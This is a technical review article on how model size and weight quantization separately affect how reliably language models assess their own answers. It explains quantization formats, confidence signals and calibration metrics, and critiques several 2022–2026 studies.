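# Model size and numerical precision: separating their effects on how reliably a language model assesses itself

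## Size, precision and how a model's self-assessment is measured

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its size, or parameter count, is the number of weights it learned in training, so a 2B model has two billion weights. Its numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits, which researchers in this area call full precision. Multiplying size by precision gives the memory the weights take up, so a 7B model needs about 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes per weight) and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

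On a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, those figures largely determine how a person can run the model. The 7B model's 14 GB at 16 bits would barely fit, and a running model also needs room for activations, temporary buffers and a cache that grows with the length of the text (Sebastian Raschka, *LLM Memory Calculator*). So the 7B model tends to run at 4 bits, while a 2B model, at 4 GB, can stay at 16. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a single-author preprint, starts from the same choice, between a 2B model at full precision, the same model at 4 bits and a 7B model at 4 bits, all of which fit in 16 GB.

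Knowing whether larger models are better at judging their own answers is useful, because a system that reports low confidence when it is wrong can pass the case to a person. But the effect of size is hard to isolate when other factors also vary. A 2B model at 16 bits and a 7B model at 4 bits differ in both size and precision, and if they come from different developers, they differ in training too. Each of these differences is a confound for the others, meaning that it varies along with the factor under study and could explain the result.

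### How quantization works

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser set of values. When no further training follows, it is called post-training quantization, which is the standard way to fit a finished model onto a GPU with little memory.

The simplest version works block by block. The software takes a short run of weights, finds the largest absolute value among them, and divides it by the largest whole number that the bit width allows. The result is the block's scale. The software then divides every weight in the block by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers together with the scale. For $b$ bits, the rule in *LQ-LoRA* (2023) comes to

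$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad q_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = s\,q_i$$

where $w_i$ is the original weight, $q_i$ the stored code and $\hat{w}_i$ the value that the model will actually use. At 4 bits the denominator is 7. Take a block of four weights whose largest is 0.70, so that the scale is 0.10:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored code | Restored weight |
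|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

Rounding has set the smallest weight to zero and changed two others slightly. If the first weight had been 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. One large weight makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares its scale, which is why real formats use small blocks, each with its own scale. Adding bits also reduces the error. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation, in which the variance of the rounding error is one-twelfth of the square of the grid spacing, so each additional bit cuts the variance roughly fourfold.

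### The formats, and their real number of bits

The label "4-bit" covers several different treatments, and the experiments on self-assessment do not all use the same one.

The 16-bit baseline is usually fp16, the standard half-precision floating-point number. Each weight has its own 16 bits and there is no shared scale. (BF16, a shortened form of the 32-bit number, takes the same space.)

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues introduced NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, in *QLoRA* (2023). It keeps the block and the scale but replaces the evenly spaced grid with 16 levels taken from the quantiles of a normal distribution. Trained weights roughly follow such a distribution, with most of them close to zero, so the levels are closer together near zero and further apart towards the extremes. As *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes, the quantization library bitsandbytes divides each weight by the largest absolute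 value in its block and assigns the result to the nearest of the 16 levels. Each block holds 64 weights, so a 32-bit scale per block adds half a bit per weight. Dettmers and colleagues reduce this to 0.127 bits by quantizing the scales as well, which they call double quantization. When the model runs, the software converts the codes back into 16-bit numbers and does the arithmetic with those. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) shows that NF4 does not minimize the rounding error and derives grids that do, correcting the claim in *QLoRA* that NF4 is information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights.

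GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is a procedure for choosing the rounded values of a model's weights. It runs sample text through the model and chooses rounded weights $\hat{W}$ to keep each layer's output close to the original, by making $\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$ small, where $W$ holds the original weights and $X$ the layer's inputs. It rounds the weights in turn, and after each step adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error. Two weights of equal size can therefore end up with different errors, depending on the inputs the layer receives when the model processes the sample text. GPTQ typically goes down to 3 or 4 bits per weight. The scales require additional storage, which depends on how many weights share each scale. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights would add an eighth of a bit per weight.

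Q5_K_M belongs to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF* page, the underlying type, Q5_K, groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight blocks with 32 weights each. Every block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, for a total of 5.5 bits per weight. The final M stands for "medium", a mixture in which some parts of the model get more bits than others. Kurt lists Q5_K_M at about 5.5 bits. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives 5.70 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the better figure to use because it covers the whole file.

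| Format | Effective bits per weight | Weights of a 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 16 | 14 GB |
| Q5_K_M | about 5.7 | about 5.0 GB |
| NF4 with 32-bit scales | 4.5 | about 3.9 GB |
| NF4 with double quantization | about 4.13 | about 3.6 GB |
| GPTQ at 4 bits | 4 plus the scales | 3.5 GB plus the scales |

The last column is plain multiplication. Actual files differ somewhat, because software often leaves selected parts of a model at higher precision.

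### What counts as self-assessment

In this literature, self-assessment means any signal from a model about whether its own answer is right. Researchers obtain this signal in several ways, and the results agree much less closely than one might hope.

Verbalized confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes in its reply because the prompt asks for one. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial systems, but it is coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put questions from three benchmarks to six models and found that the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's reports. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those. Small or quantized models also sometimes leave the number out. An experimenter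 then has to decide how to handle the missing numbers, and a score computed only on the replies that contain a number describes a selected set of replies.

Internal confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. One common version, which Ferdous uses, is their mean:

$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $T$ is the number of tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99 has an internal confidence of 0.83. The average should cover only the answer. Ferdous notes that including the digits of a stated confidence would leak the verbalized signal into the internal one and make any comparison of the two circular.

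Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a signal called P(True). The model proposes an answer, then sees the question and that answer together and judges whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true". The model makes this judgement after the answer is finished, whereas internal confidence is a by-product of writing it. Models tend to rate their own samples as too plausible, but Kadavath and colleagues improved the judgement by first showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

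Finally, an experimenter can have the model answer and then choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Each choice gives one bit of data. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right answers that the model keeps, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers that it keeps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a yes-or-no judgement with the same two rates. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that keeps every answer has a perfect hit rate but shows no self-assessment.

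There is no reason to expect quantization to affect all of these confidence signals in the same way. Internal confidence and P(True) are probabilities, so rounding the weights disturbs them directly. A stated number or a decision to withdraw is generated text. If the model always picks its most probable token, a small disturbance changes that text only when it makes a different token the most probable.

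### The measures

For each of $N$ answers, $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a_i$ is its correctness, 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

**Expected calibration error (ECE).** Calibration is agreement between the level of stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers with a confidence near 0.8, about 80% should be right. To get a single number, the analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

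$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Zero is perfect. The choice of bins is less innocent than it looks. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten that contain equal numbers of answers. With verbalized confidence heaped on two or three values, most bins of equal width stand empty, and the whole estimate rests on the few that remain.

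The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and correctness $a_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2$, and lower is better. It depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

**Error-detection AUROC.** Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the right one received the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

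$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers have 0.9 and 0.6. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in three, the two tie in two, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one. Counting each tie as half a point gives 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Some papers call the same quantity Type-2 AUROC or AUROC2. When the model only chooses whether to keep or withdraw each answer, it reduces to $(1 + H - F)/2$.

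This measure is hard to estimate for accurate models because they make few errors. At 95% accuracy on 100 questions, the estimate depends on only five wrong answers.

**Meta-d′ and M-ratio.** A model that is better at a task also has more to go on when it judges its answers, and it would be useful to take that advantage out. Signal detection theory, a body of statistics from psychology, offers a way. Take statements that are either true or false. Let $h$ be the share of true statements that the model calls true, and $f$ the share of false statements that it calls true. Its sensitivity on the task is

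$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $h = 0.84$ and $f = 0.16$, $d'$ is about 2. Next comes the confidence. Meta-d′ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the usual estimate, a maximum-likelihood fit. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by $d'$. If the confidence ratings in the example were only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 1.4, the M-ratio would be 0.7, and some information that went into the answers would be missing from the confidence. At 1 nothing is missing. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reads values above 1 as confidence that carries more information than the answers alone would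 lead one to expect.

This analysis assumes a choice between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" does not offer. To calculate an M-ratio for such questions, analysts have to use correct and incorrect answers in place of the two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) objects that $d'$ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness by confidence, which pushes their ratio towards 1 by construction. The remaining variation mostly reflects a difference in spread between the confidence scores of right and wrong answers. Ranking the models in that paper by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by a measure of this difference (a rank correlation of 0.95). The objection seems sound, and it also applies to other results. Dai and Wang, for example, report M-ratios between 0.62 and 0.92 on multiple-choice and free-form questions,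 with $d'$ itself calculated from the confidence scores.

**Area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).** Sort the answers from most to least confident and let the system answer only the first $k$. Coverage is $k/N$, and risk is the share of errors among those $k$. The area is the average risk over all values of $k$:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - a_{(j)}\bigr)$$

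where $a_{(j)}$ is the correctness of the $j$-th most confident answer. Lower is better. Four answers in the order right, right, right, wrong give 0.06, and the order right, right, wrong, right gives 0.15. This comes closest to what a deployed system cares about, but it falls when accuracy rises even if the ranking gets no better.

### Why calibration and discrimination come apart

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 on every question, and is right on 60% of the questions in one test and 85% in another. Dai and Wang found confidence distributions not so far from this constant 0.9.

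| Measure | 60% accuracy | 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve, ties in random order | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The confidence is always 0.9, so the calibration error is the gap between 0.9 and the accuracy. It shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05, and the Brier score and the risk-coverage area also improve. But the confidence doesn't help find errors in either test, because every correct answer ties with every wrong one, which keeps the AUROC at 0.5.

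The reverse also happens. Suppose a model with 85% accuracy assigns a confidence of 0.35 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 1, but its calibration error is 0.59. This model is far more useful than the first, because a simple rescaling of its confidence values would fix the calibration. The first model assigns the same confidence to every answer, so rescaling can't produce a ranking.

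Calibration error can mislead when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models are usually more accurate. If a small and a large model both report 0.9 confidence whatever the question, the large one will look better calibrated on any test where its accuracy is closer to 90%, even if its self-assessment is no better. Calibration error alone therefore cannot show whether a model has become better at detecting its own mistakes, which is essentially why Ferdous uses error-detection AUROC as the primary measure.

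### Two sizes, two precisions

The cleanest way to separate the effects of size and precision is to test two model sizes, each at the same two precisions. Suppose an experimenter does this with two models from one model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer released under one name and that largely share architecture and training. The error-detection AUROCs below are invented.

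| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 7B | 0.88 | 0.86 |

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single fixed level of the other. Along the rows, quantization lowers the score by 0.10 at 2B and 0.02 at 7B. Down the columns, the larger size raises it by 0.08 at 16 bits and 0.16 at 4 bits. The table therefore gives no single value for the effect of quantization or of size.

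The interaction is the difference between the two simple effects of a factor. For quantization it is −0.02 minus −0.10, or 0.08, and for size it is 0.16 minus 0.08, also 0.08. The two results always agree because they combine the same four numbers in a different order. Here, the interaction means that the larger model loses less from rounding. However, AUROC cannot exceed 1, and differences shrink as scores approach that limit, so part of an interaction may be due to the ceiling when scores are high.

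Someone with a 16 GB card is likely to compare the 2B model at 16 bits with the 7B model at 4 bits. These settings are diagonal from each other in the table, so both size and precision change between them. The 7B model leads by 0.06, which is the 0.08 gain from size at 16 bits minus the 0.02 loss from quantizing the 7B model. The two scores alone can't show this split. If the 7B model had scored 0.96 at 16 bits, the gain from size would have been 0.16 and the loss from quantization 0.10, but the lead would still be 0.06.

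Testing the large model at full precision would decide between these accounts, but that model does not fit comfortably on the graphics card. Ferdous's experiment, with models of the Qwen2-VL family, fills the other three cells of the size-by-precision table. Three cells are enough to estimate one simple effect of each factor, but estimating the interaction requires all four. Even a full table isolates the effect of size only if the models in the two rows differ in little else. If one row holds a 2B model from one developer and the other a 7B model from another, the difference between the rows will also include the effects of whatever the two developers did differently in training.

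## Comparing models from different laboratories

Comparisons across developers are common because anyone can download released models and ask them all the same questions. The largest covers 80 models at mixed precisions. A smaller comparison covers seven models at a single precision, which only partly controls for one of the confounds.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models, from 0.6B to 671B parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was uncertain.

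Each reply yielded three confidence signals. One was the stated number. Another was internal confidence, calculated as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

As defined, this average covers the whole reply, including the explanation and the digits of the stated confidence, which Ferdous deliberately leaves out. For the remaining signal, a separate model (Llama 4 Maverick) read the reply with the number removed and scored how certain the wording sounded. Tao and colleagues dropped replies when they could not extract an answer or a confidence. These made up 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 replies for the smallest model.

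They conclude that larger models generally give more reliable confidence. Their best evidence is the Qwen3 family from Alibaba, whose models had similar training. These are its dense models, which use all their weights for every token, with reasoning switched off:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, hedging | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
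| 0.6B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.7B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 8B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 32B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The AUROC of stated confidence for detecting errors rises from near chance to 0.69 at 4B, then doesn't improve with a further eightfold increase in size. Calibration error keeps falling, but this seems to be almost entirely due to rising accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the calibration error and accuracy columns gives its average confidence. That sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size, so the models apparently all stated about 90% confidence on average.

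By contrast, small models score highest on the hedging signal. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out cues about uncertainty. The judge tended to give such replies low confidence, and many of them were wrong. The AUROC rose because following instructions correlates with being right, so the increase is little evidence of better self-assessment.

Differences between developers are as large as these size effects. Among models of 7B to 9B, the AUROC of the stated number is 0.50 for Mistral 7B (v0.1), 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.64 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.71 for Qwen3 8B. This 0.22 range is wider than the 0.19 gap between the worst and best Qwen3 models in the table, which differ in size by up to a factor of fifty. A trend line through all 80 models would therefore depend heavily on which developers supplied the small ones.

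Tao and colleagues report a mild degradation from quantization, typically within 5%, that is more noticeable in smaller models. They base this on seven pairs, each consisting of a Qwen3 model and its quantized copy. Five of the copies, at sizes from 0.6B to 14B, use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The other two, at 14B and 32B, use AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), which usually stores weights at 4 bits.

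| Pair | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, FP8 | +0.006 | 0.000 | −0.014 |
| 1.7B, FP8 | +0.027 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| 4B, FP8 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.009 |
| 8B, FP8 | −0.004 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| 14B, FP8 | +0.002 | −0.001 | +0.010 |
| 14B, AWQ | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.008 |
| 32B, AWQ | −0.017 | −0.012 | +0.001 |

An AUROC near 0.7 estimated from 10,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.005, so most of these differences could be noise. The claim about smaller models has little support here, because the hedging signal worsened most at 0.6B but the stated number improved in the two smallest models. These pairs isolate the effect of precision far better than the rest of the survey isolates the effect of size. However, they include no 4-bit model below 14B, so they don't show what 4-bit rounding does to a small model.

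Precision also varies among the surveyed models that have no matched copy at another precision. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick appear only in FP8, so some of the largest open models in the survey are quantized.

### Seven small models at one precision

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) ran seven models at the same precision, Q5_K_M, or about 5.7 bits per weight. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and an 8B Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each answered 524 open questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who preregistered the hypotheses and analysis.

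On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, and this share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Error-detection AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

This heaping limits the AUROC. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of the questions and gives the same top value to 92% of its answers. Even if the other 8% are all wrong answers, 22 of every 30 wrong answers still tie with every right one, and the AUROC can't exceed 0.63. A real model's AUROC can be somewhat higher because values between 95 and 100 also differ from each other.

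Before interpreting any such score, Cacioli applies a validity screen adapted from personality questionnaires in clinical psychology. Confidence of 50 or more counts as high and anything below as low, which gives a table of four cells: high or low confidence, on right or wrong answers. The main rules then apply in order:

1. The model is invalid if it uses fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its answers fall on one side of 50.
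2. If any of the four cells holds fewer than five answers, the data are insufficient.
3. The model is invalid if at least half of its right answers have low confidence.
4. The model is invalid if at least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence.
5. The model is invalid if low confidence is clearly more common on right answers than on wrong ones.

Rules 3 to 5 also require the confidence interval to support the verdict. The first rule was enough to classify all seven models as invalid. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50. The other five gave high confidence to between 94.9% and 98.6% of their wrong answers.

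"Invalid" here means that the model almost never stated a confidence below 50. That cutoff makes the verdict less informative than it sounds. A model that stated 95 or 100 for every right answer and 60 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC and still fail the first rule. Cacioli argues that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs, which is fair, but the share of answers at the ceiling already shows that problem.

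A second prompt replaced the number with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With this prompt, five models' accuracy fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%, probably because the prompt instructed the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" before it had given one. Most models presumably returned a class and no answer. We therefore can't tell from this part of the study whether a verbal scale would have helped.

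Precision could still affect the results even though every model ran at Q5_K_M. Rounding could contribute to what all seven models have in common, and without a 16-bit run of the same models, we can't tell how much of the 91.7% it explains. Rounding may also affect some models more than others. If it harms a 3B model more than a 9B model, the gap between them at Q5_K_M includes that extra harm and overstates the effect of size at full precision. Cacioli cites an earlier paper by the same author as evidence that AUROC is stable under quantization. The loss at 5.7 bits may well be small, but this study doesn't measure it.

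Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, ran three of the seven models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) at 16 bits, along with two others. Stated confidence reached an average AUROC of 0.702 over four datasets, higher than the best of Cacioli's seven. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the higher precision, because the prompt, the datasets and two of the five models also differ.

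**The contrast with Gemma 3 27B.** In discussing the limited range of sizes, Cacioli notes that a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, produced graded confidences in another study. The natural reading is that larger models use more of the scale. That study is by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, who work at Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemma. Their main subject is where in the network a stated confidence arises. Size is only one of the differences between the two experiments:

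| | Cacioli | Kumaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3B to 9B | 27B |
| Family | Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, DeepSeek distillation | Gemma 3 |
| Precision | Q5_K_M | not stated |
| Prompt | answer and confidence in one reply | confidence in a separate step, with the answer shown in the prompt |
| AUROC on TriviaQA | 0.527 to 0.683, stated number | 0.71 with ten classes, 0.73 with a number |

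Kumaran and colleagues also found graded confidence ratings in a 7B model and saturated ones in a 24B model, which counts against an explanation by size. The 7B model, Qwen2.5 7B, is one of those Cacioli classed as invalid. With the two-step class prompt, it had a calibration error of only 0.06 on TriviaQA, and its ratings were spread widely enough that the experimenters could draw their low-confidence examples from "Unlikely" and their high-confidence ones from "Likely". The 24B model, a reasoning model called Magistral Small, put about 92% of its answers in the top class.

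Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.65, which is within Cacioli's range. The two-step prompt seems to have changed how the model used the scale more than how well it detected its errors. The contrast with Gemma is therefore weak evidence about size.

### Other differences between developers

"Size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model because it sends each token through only some of its weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30B weights but uses 3B per token. With reasoning off, it beat the dense Qwen3-32B on AUROC by 0.043 to 0.045 on all three signals in the survey by Tao and colleagues. They say it was also better calibrated on the hedging signal, but their table shows this only with reasoning on (an error of 0.05 against 0.09). With reasoning off, the dense model's error was slightly lower (0.22 against 0.24). This single comparison doesn't establish that the architecture helps, but a chart of AUROC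 against size would look different depending on whether this model was plotted at 30B or 3B.

Tokenizers also differ between developers, and none of these studies isolates their effect. They could affect internal confidence when it is measured as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Suppose two models each give an answer a total probability of 0.5, but the answer is one token for the first model and two for the second. The geometric mean is 0.5 for the first and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ for the second, even though both models are equally confident. Using the confidence a model states as a number avoids this particular problem.

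The closest comparison to a controlled test of training data is between two generations of a model from the same developer at the same nominal size. The AUROC of the stated number rose from 0.61 for Gemma 2 27B to 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B, but fell slightly from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.69 for Qwen3 32B. New generations usually change architecture and post-training as well as data, so these figures show the combined effect of all three, and there is little direct evidence about data alone.

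Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, has a much better test. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. They also ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers and fixed text that separate the user's turn from the model's. Calibration error, computed from the probabilities of all four answer letters, came out as follows:

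| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning adds 0.13 on average and the template another 0.03. Among the base models, the larger one has almost no advantage, and in Gemma 3 it is worse calibrated. After tuning, the larger model is better calibrated in all three families, by 0.06 to 0.18. Much of the apparent effect of size on calibration in released assistants may therefore arise because tuning harms calibration more in smaller models.

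This appears to conflict with Tao and colleagues, who report that post-training improves every signal. In their own tables, however, post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities at all six Qwen3 sizes they tested, which agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. It improved the calibration of the stated number at all six, and on this the two papers do disagree. The difference probably comes from the protocol. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong, so a model that rates every option highly does very badly.

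Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked the model to state its confidence in the answer. The stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. This bias varied by model family, from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 27B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. The smaller model had the larger bias in Llama, but the larger model did in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The wording also changed slightly with the position ("your answer" became "the answer"), so position may not account for all of the bias.

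The bias matters when comparing Cacioli's results with those of Kumaran and colleagues. Cacioli's models rated an answer in their own reply. Kumaran and colleagues put Gemma 3 27B's answer inside the prompt, although the prompt did describe it as one the model had given earlier. If the position of the answer matters as much as it did on MMLU, the two-step prompt alone would lower confidence. The difference between the results is in the same direction, and a reader might otherwise attribute it to model size.

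Templates can also turn the same prompt into different text for different models. Kim and Kang point out that the Qwen2.5 template adds a default system prompt naming the model and its maker, while the Llama 3 and Mistral 7B templates add none.

Qwen3 allows the effect of reasoning to be isolated because the same weights can run with or without written reasoning before the answer. Turning reasoning on raised the AUROC of the 4B model's stated confidence from 0.69 to 0.78, while the 32B model without reasoning scored 0.69. Someone comparing a small model that uses reasoning with a large one that doesn't could easily conclude that greater size makes self-assessment less reliable.

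Part of the gain may be due to selection. Reasoning models more often reached the limit on reply length before giving an answer, and Tao and colleagues dropped those replies. If the dropped questions were harder, the remaining ones make the model look better than it is. The 91.5% accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14B model, is suspicious because DeepSeek's 671B reasoning model scored 84.6%.

Finally, the scoring protocol alone can reverse a result. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Internal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question, below the 0.70 for stated confidence, but 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

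Across five models and four datasets, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, with confidence intervals that excluded zero on both sides. There were also 8 such reversals in calibration error. The wording of the instruction caused most of the shift. Grading also mattered. Moving from a lenient rule to exact matching changed the gap in calibration error by 0.18 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt.

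The calibration error of Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence is 0.16 in the work of Kumaran and colleagues, 0.23 in the survey by Tao and colleagues, and 0.68 in the work of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The three studies used different questions as well as different protocols, but their scores for this one model are further apart than the survey's scores for Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 32B.

### Choosing among released models

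Comparing models from different developers can show that a problem is widespread. Cacioli found that stated confidences clustered at a few values in models from several developers, so anyone who plans to ask a small model for only a percentage should expect the same and check for it.

These comparisons also help someone choose a released model, provided that the test resembles the intended use, because that choice doesn't require knowing whether a model's advantage comes from its size or its training. In the survey by Tao and colleagues, three Qwen3 configurations need roughly 8 GB for their weights: 4B at 16 bits, 8B in FP8 and 14B in AWQ. Their AUROCs for the stated confidence number are nearly equal, at 0.69, 0.71 and 0.70, while their accuracies are 0.53, 0.59 and 0.62. The 14B model is therefore the sensible choice of the three for this benchmark and prompt. If longer replies are acceptable,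 the 4B model with reasoning on does better than all three, with an AUROC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.77, although the dropped replies may have raised its scores.

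## Size trends within a single model family

Comparing models within one family removes many of the differences between developers, so a trend across its sizes is better evidence about size than a trend across a mixed collection. Four studies have looked for such a trend, each with a different kind of self-assessment, and their results conflict on whether larger models do better.

### Token probabilities and P(True) in one developer's models

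In the earliest of the four studies, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested the company's own models at 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. The models shared an architecture, and each trained on 850 billion tokens. The main experiments used base models, which had no instruction tuning, so post-training can't explain the trend.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and the probability a model gave to each option's letter served as its confidence. Calibration error fell with size in almost all cases, and it also fell when the prompt included a few solved examples. Good calibration depended on the question format, though. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely.

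In the Qwen3 models of the previous section, calibration error fell because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed at about 90%. That explanation fits less well here, because Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks. When a model is unsure, its token probabilities can spread over several options, whereas the confidence it states as a number tends to stay near the top of the scale.

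When the models used P(True) to judge their own sampled answers to open questions, the larger ones almost always did better. The gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the answers it rated above 50% also widened with size. But each model judged a different set of answers, and Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from small models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging. A large model judging its own answers therefore has a harder task, and the trend may understate its advantage. On programming problems, small models almost always fail, so they can get a good Brier score by rating nearly everything as false, and the score doesn't improve with size.

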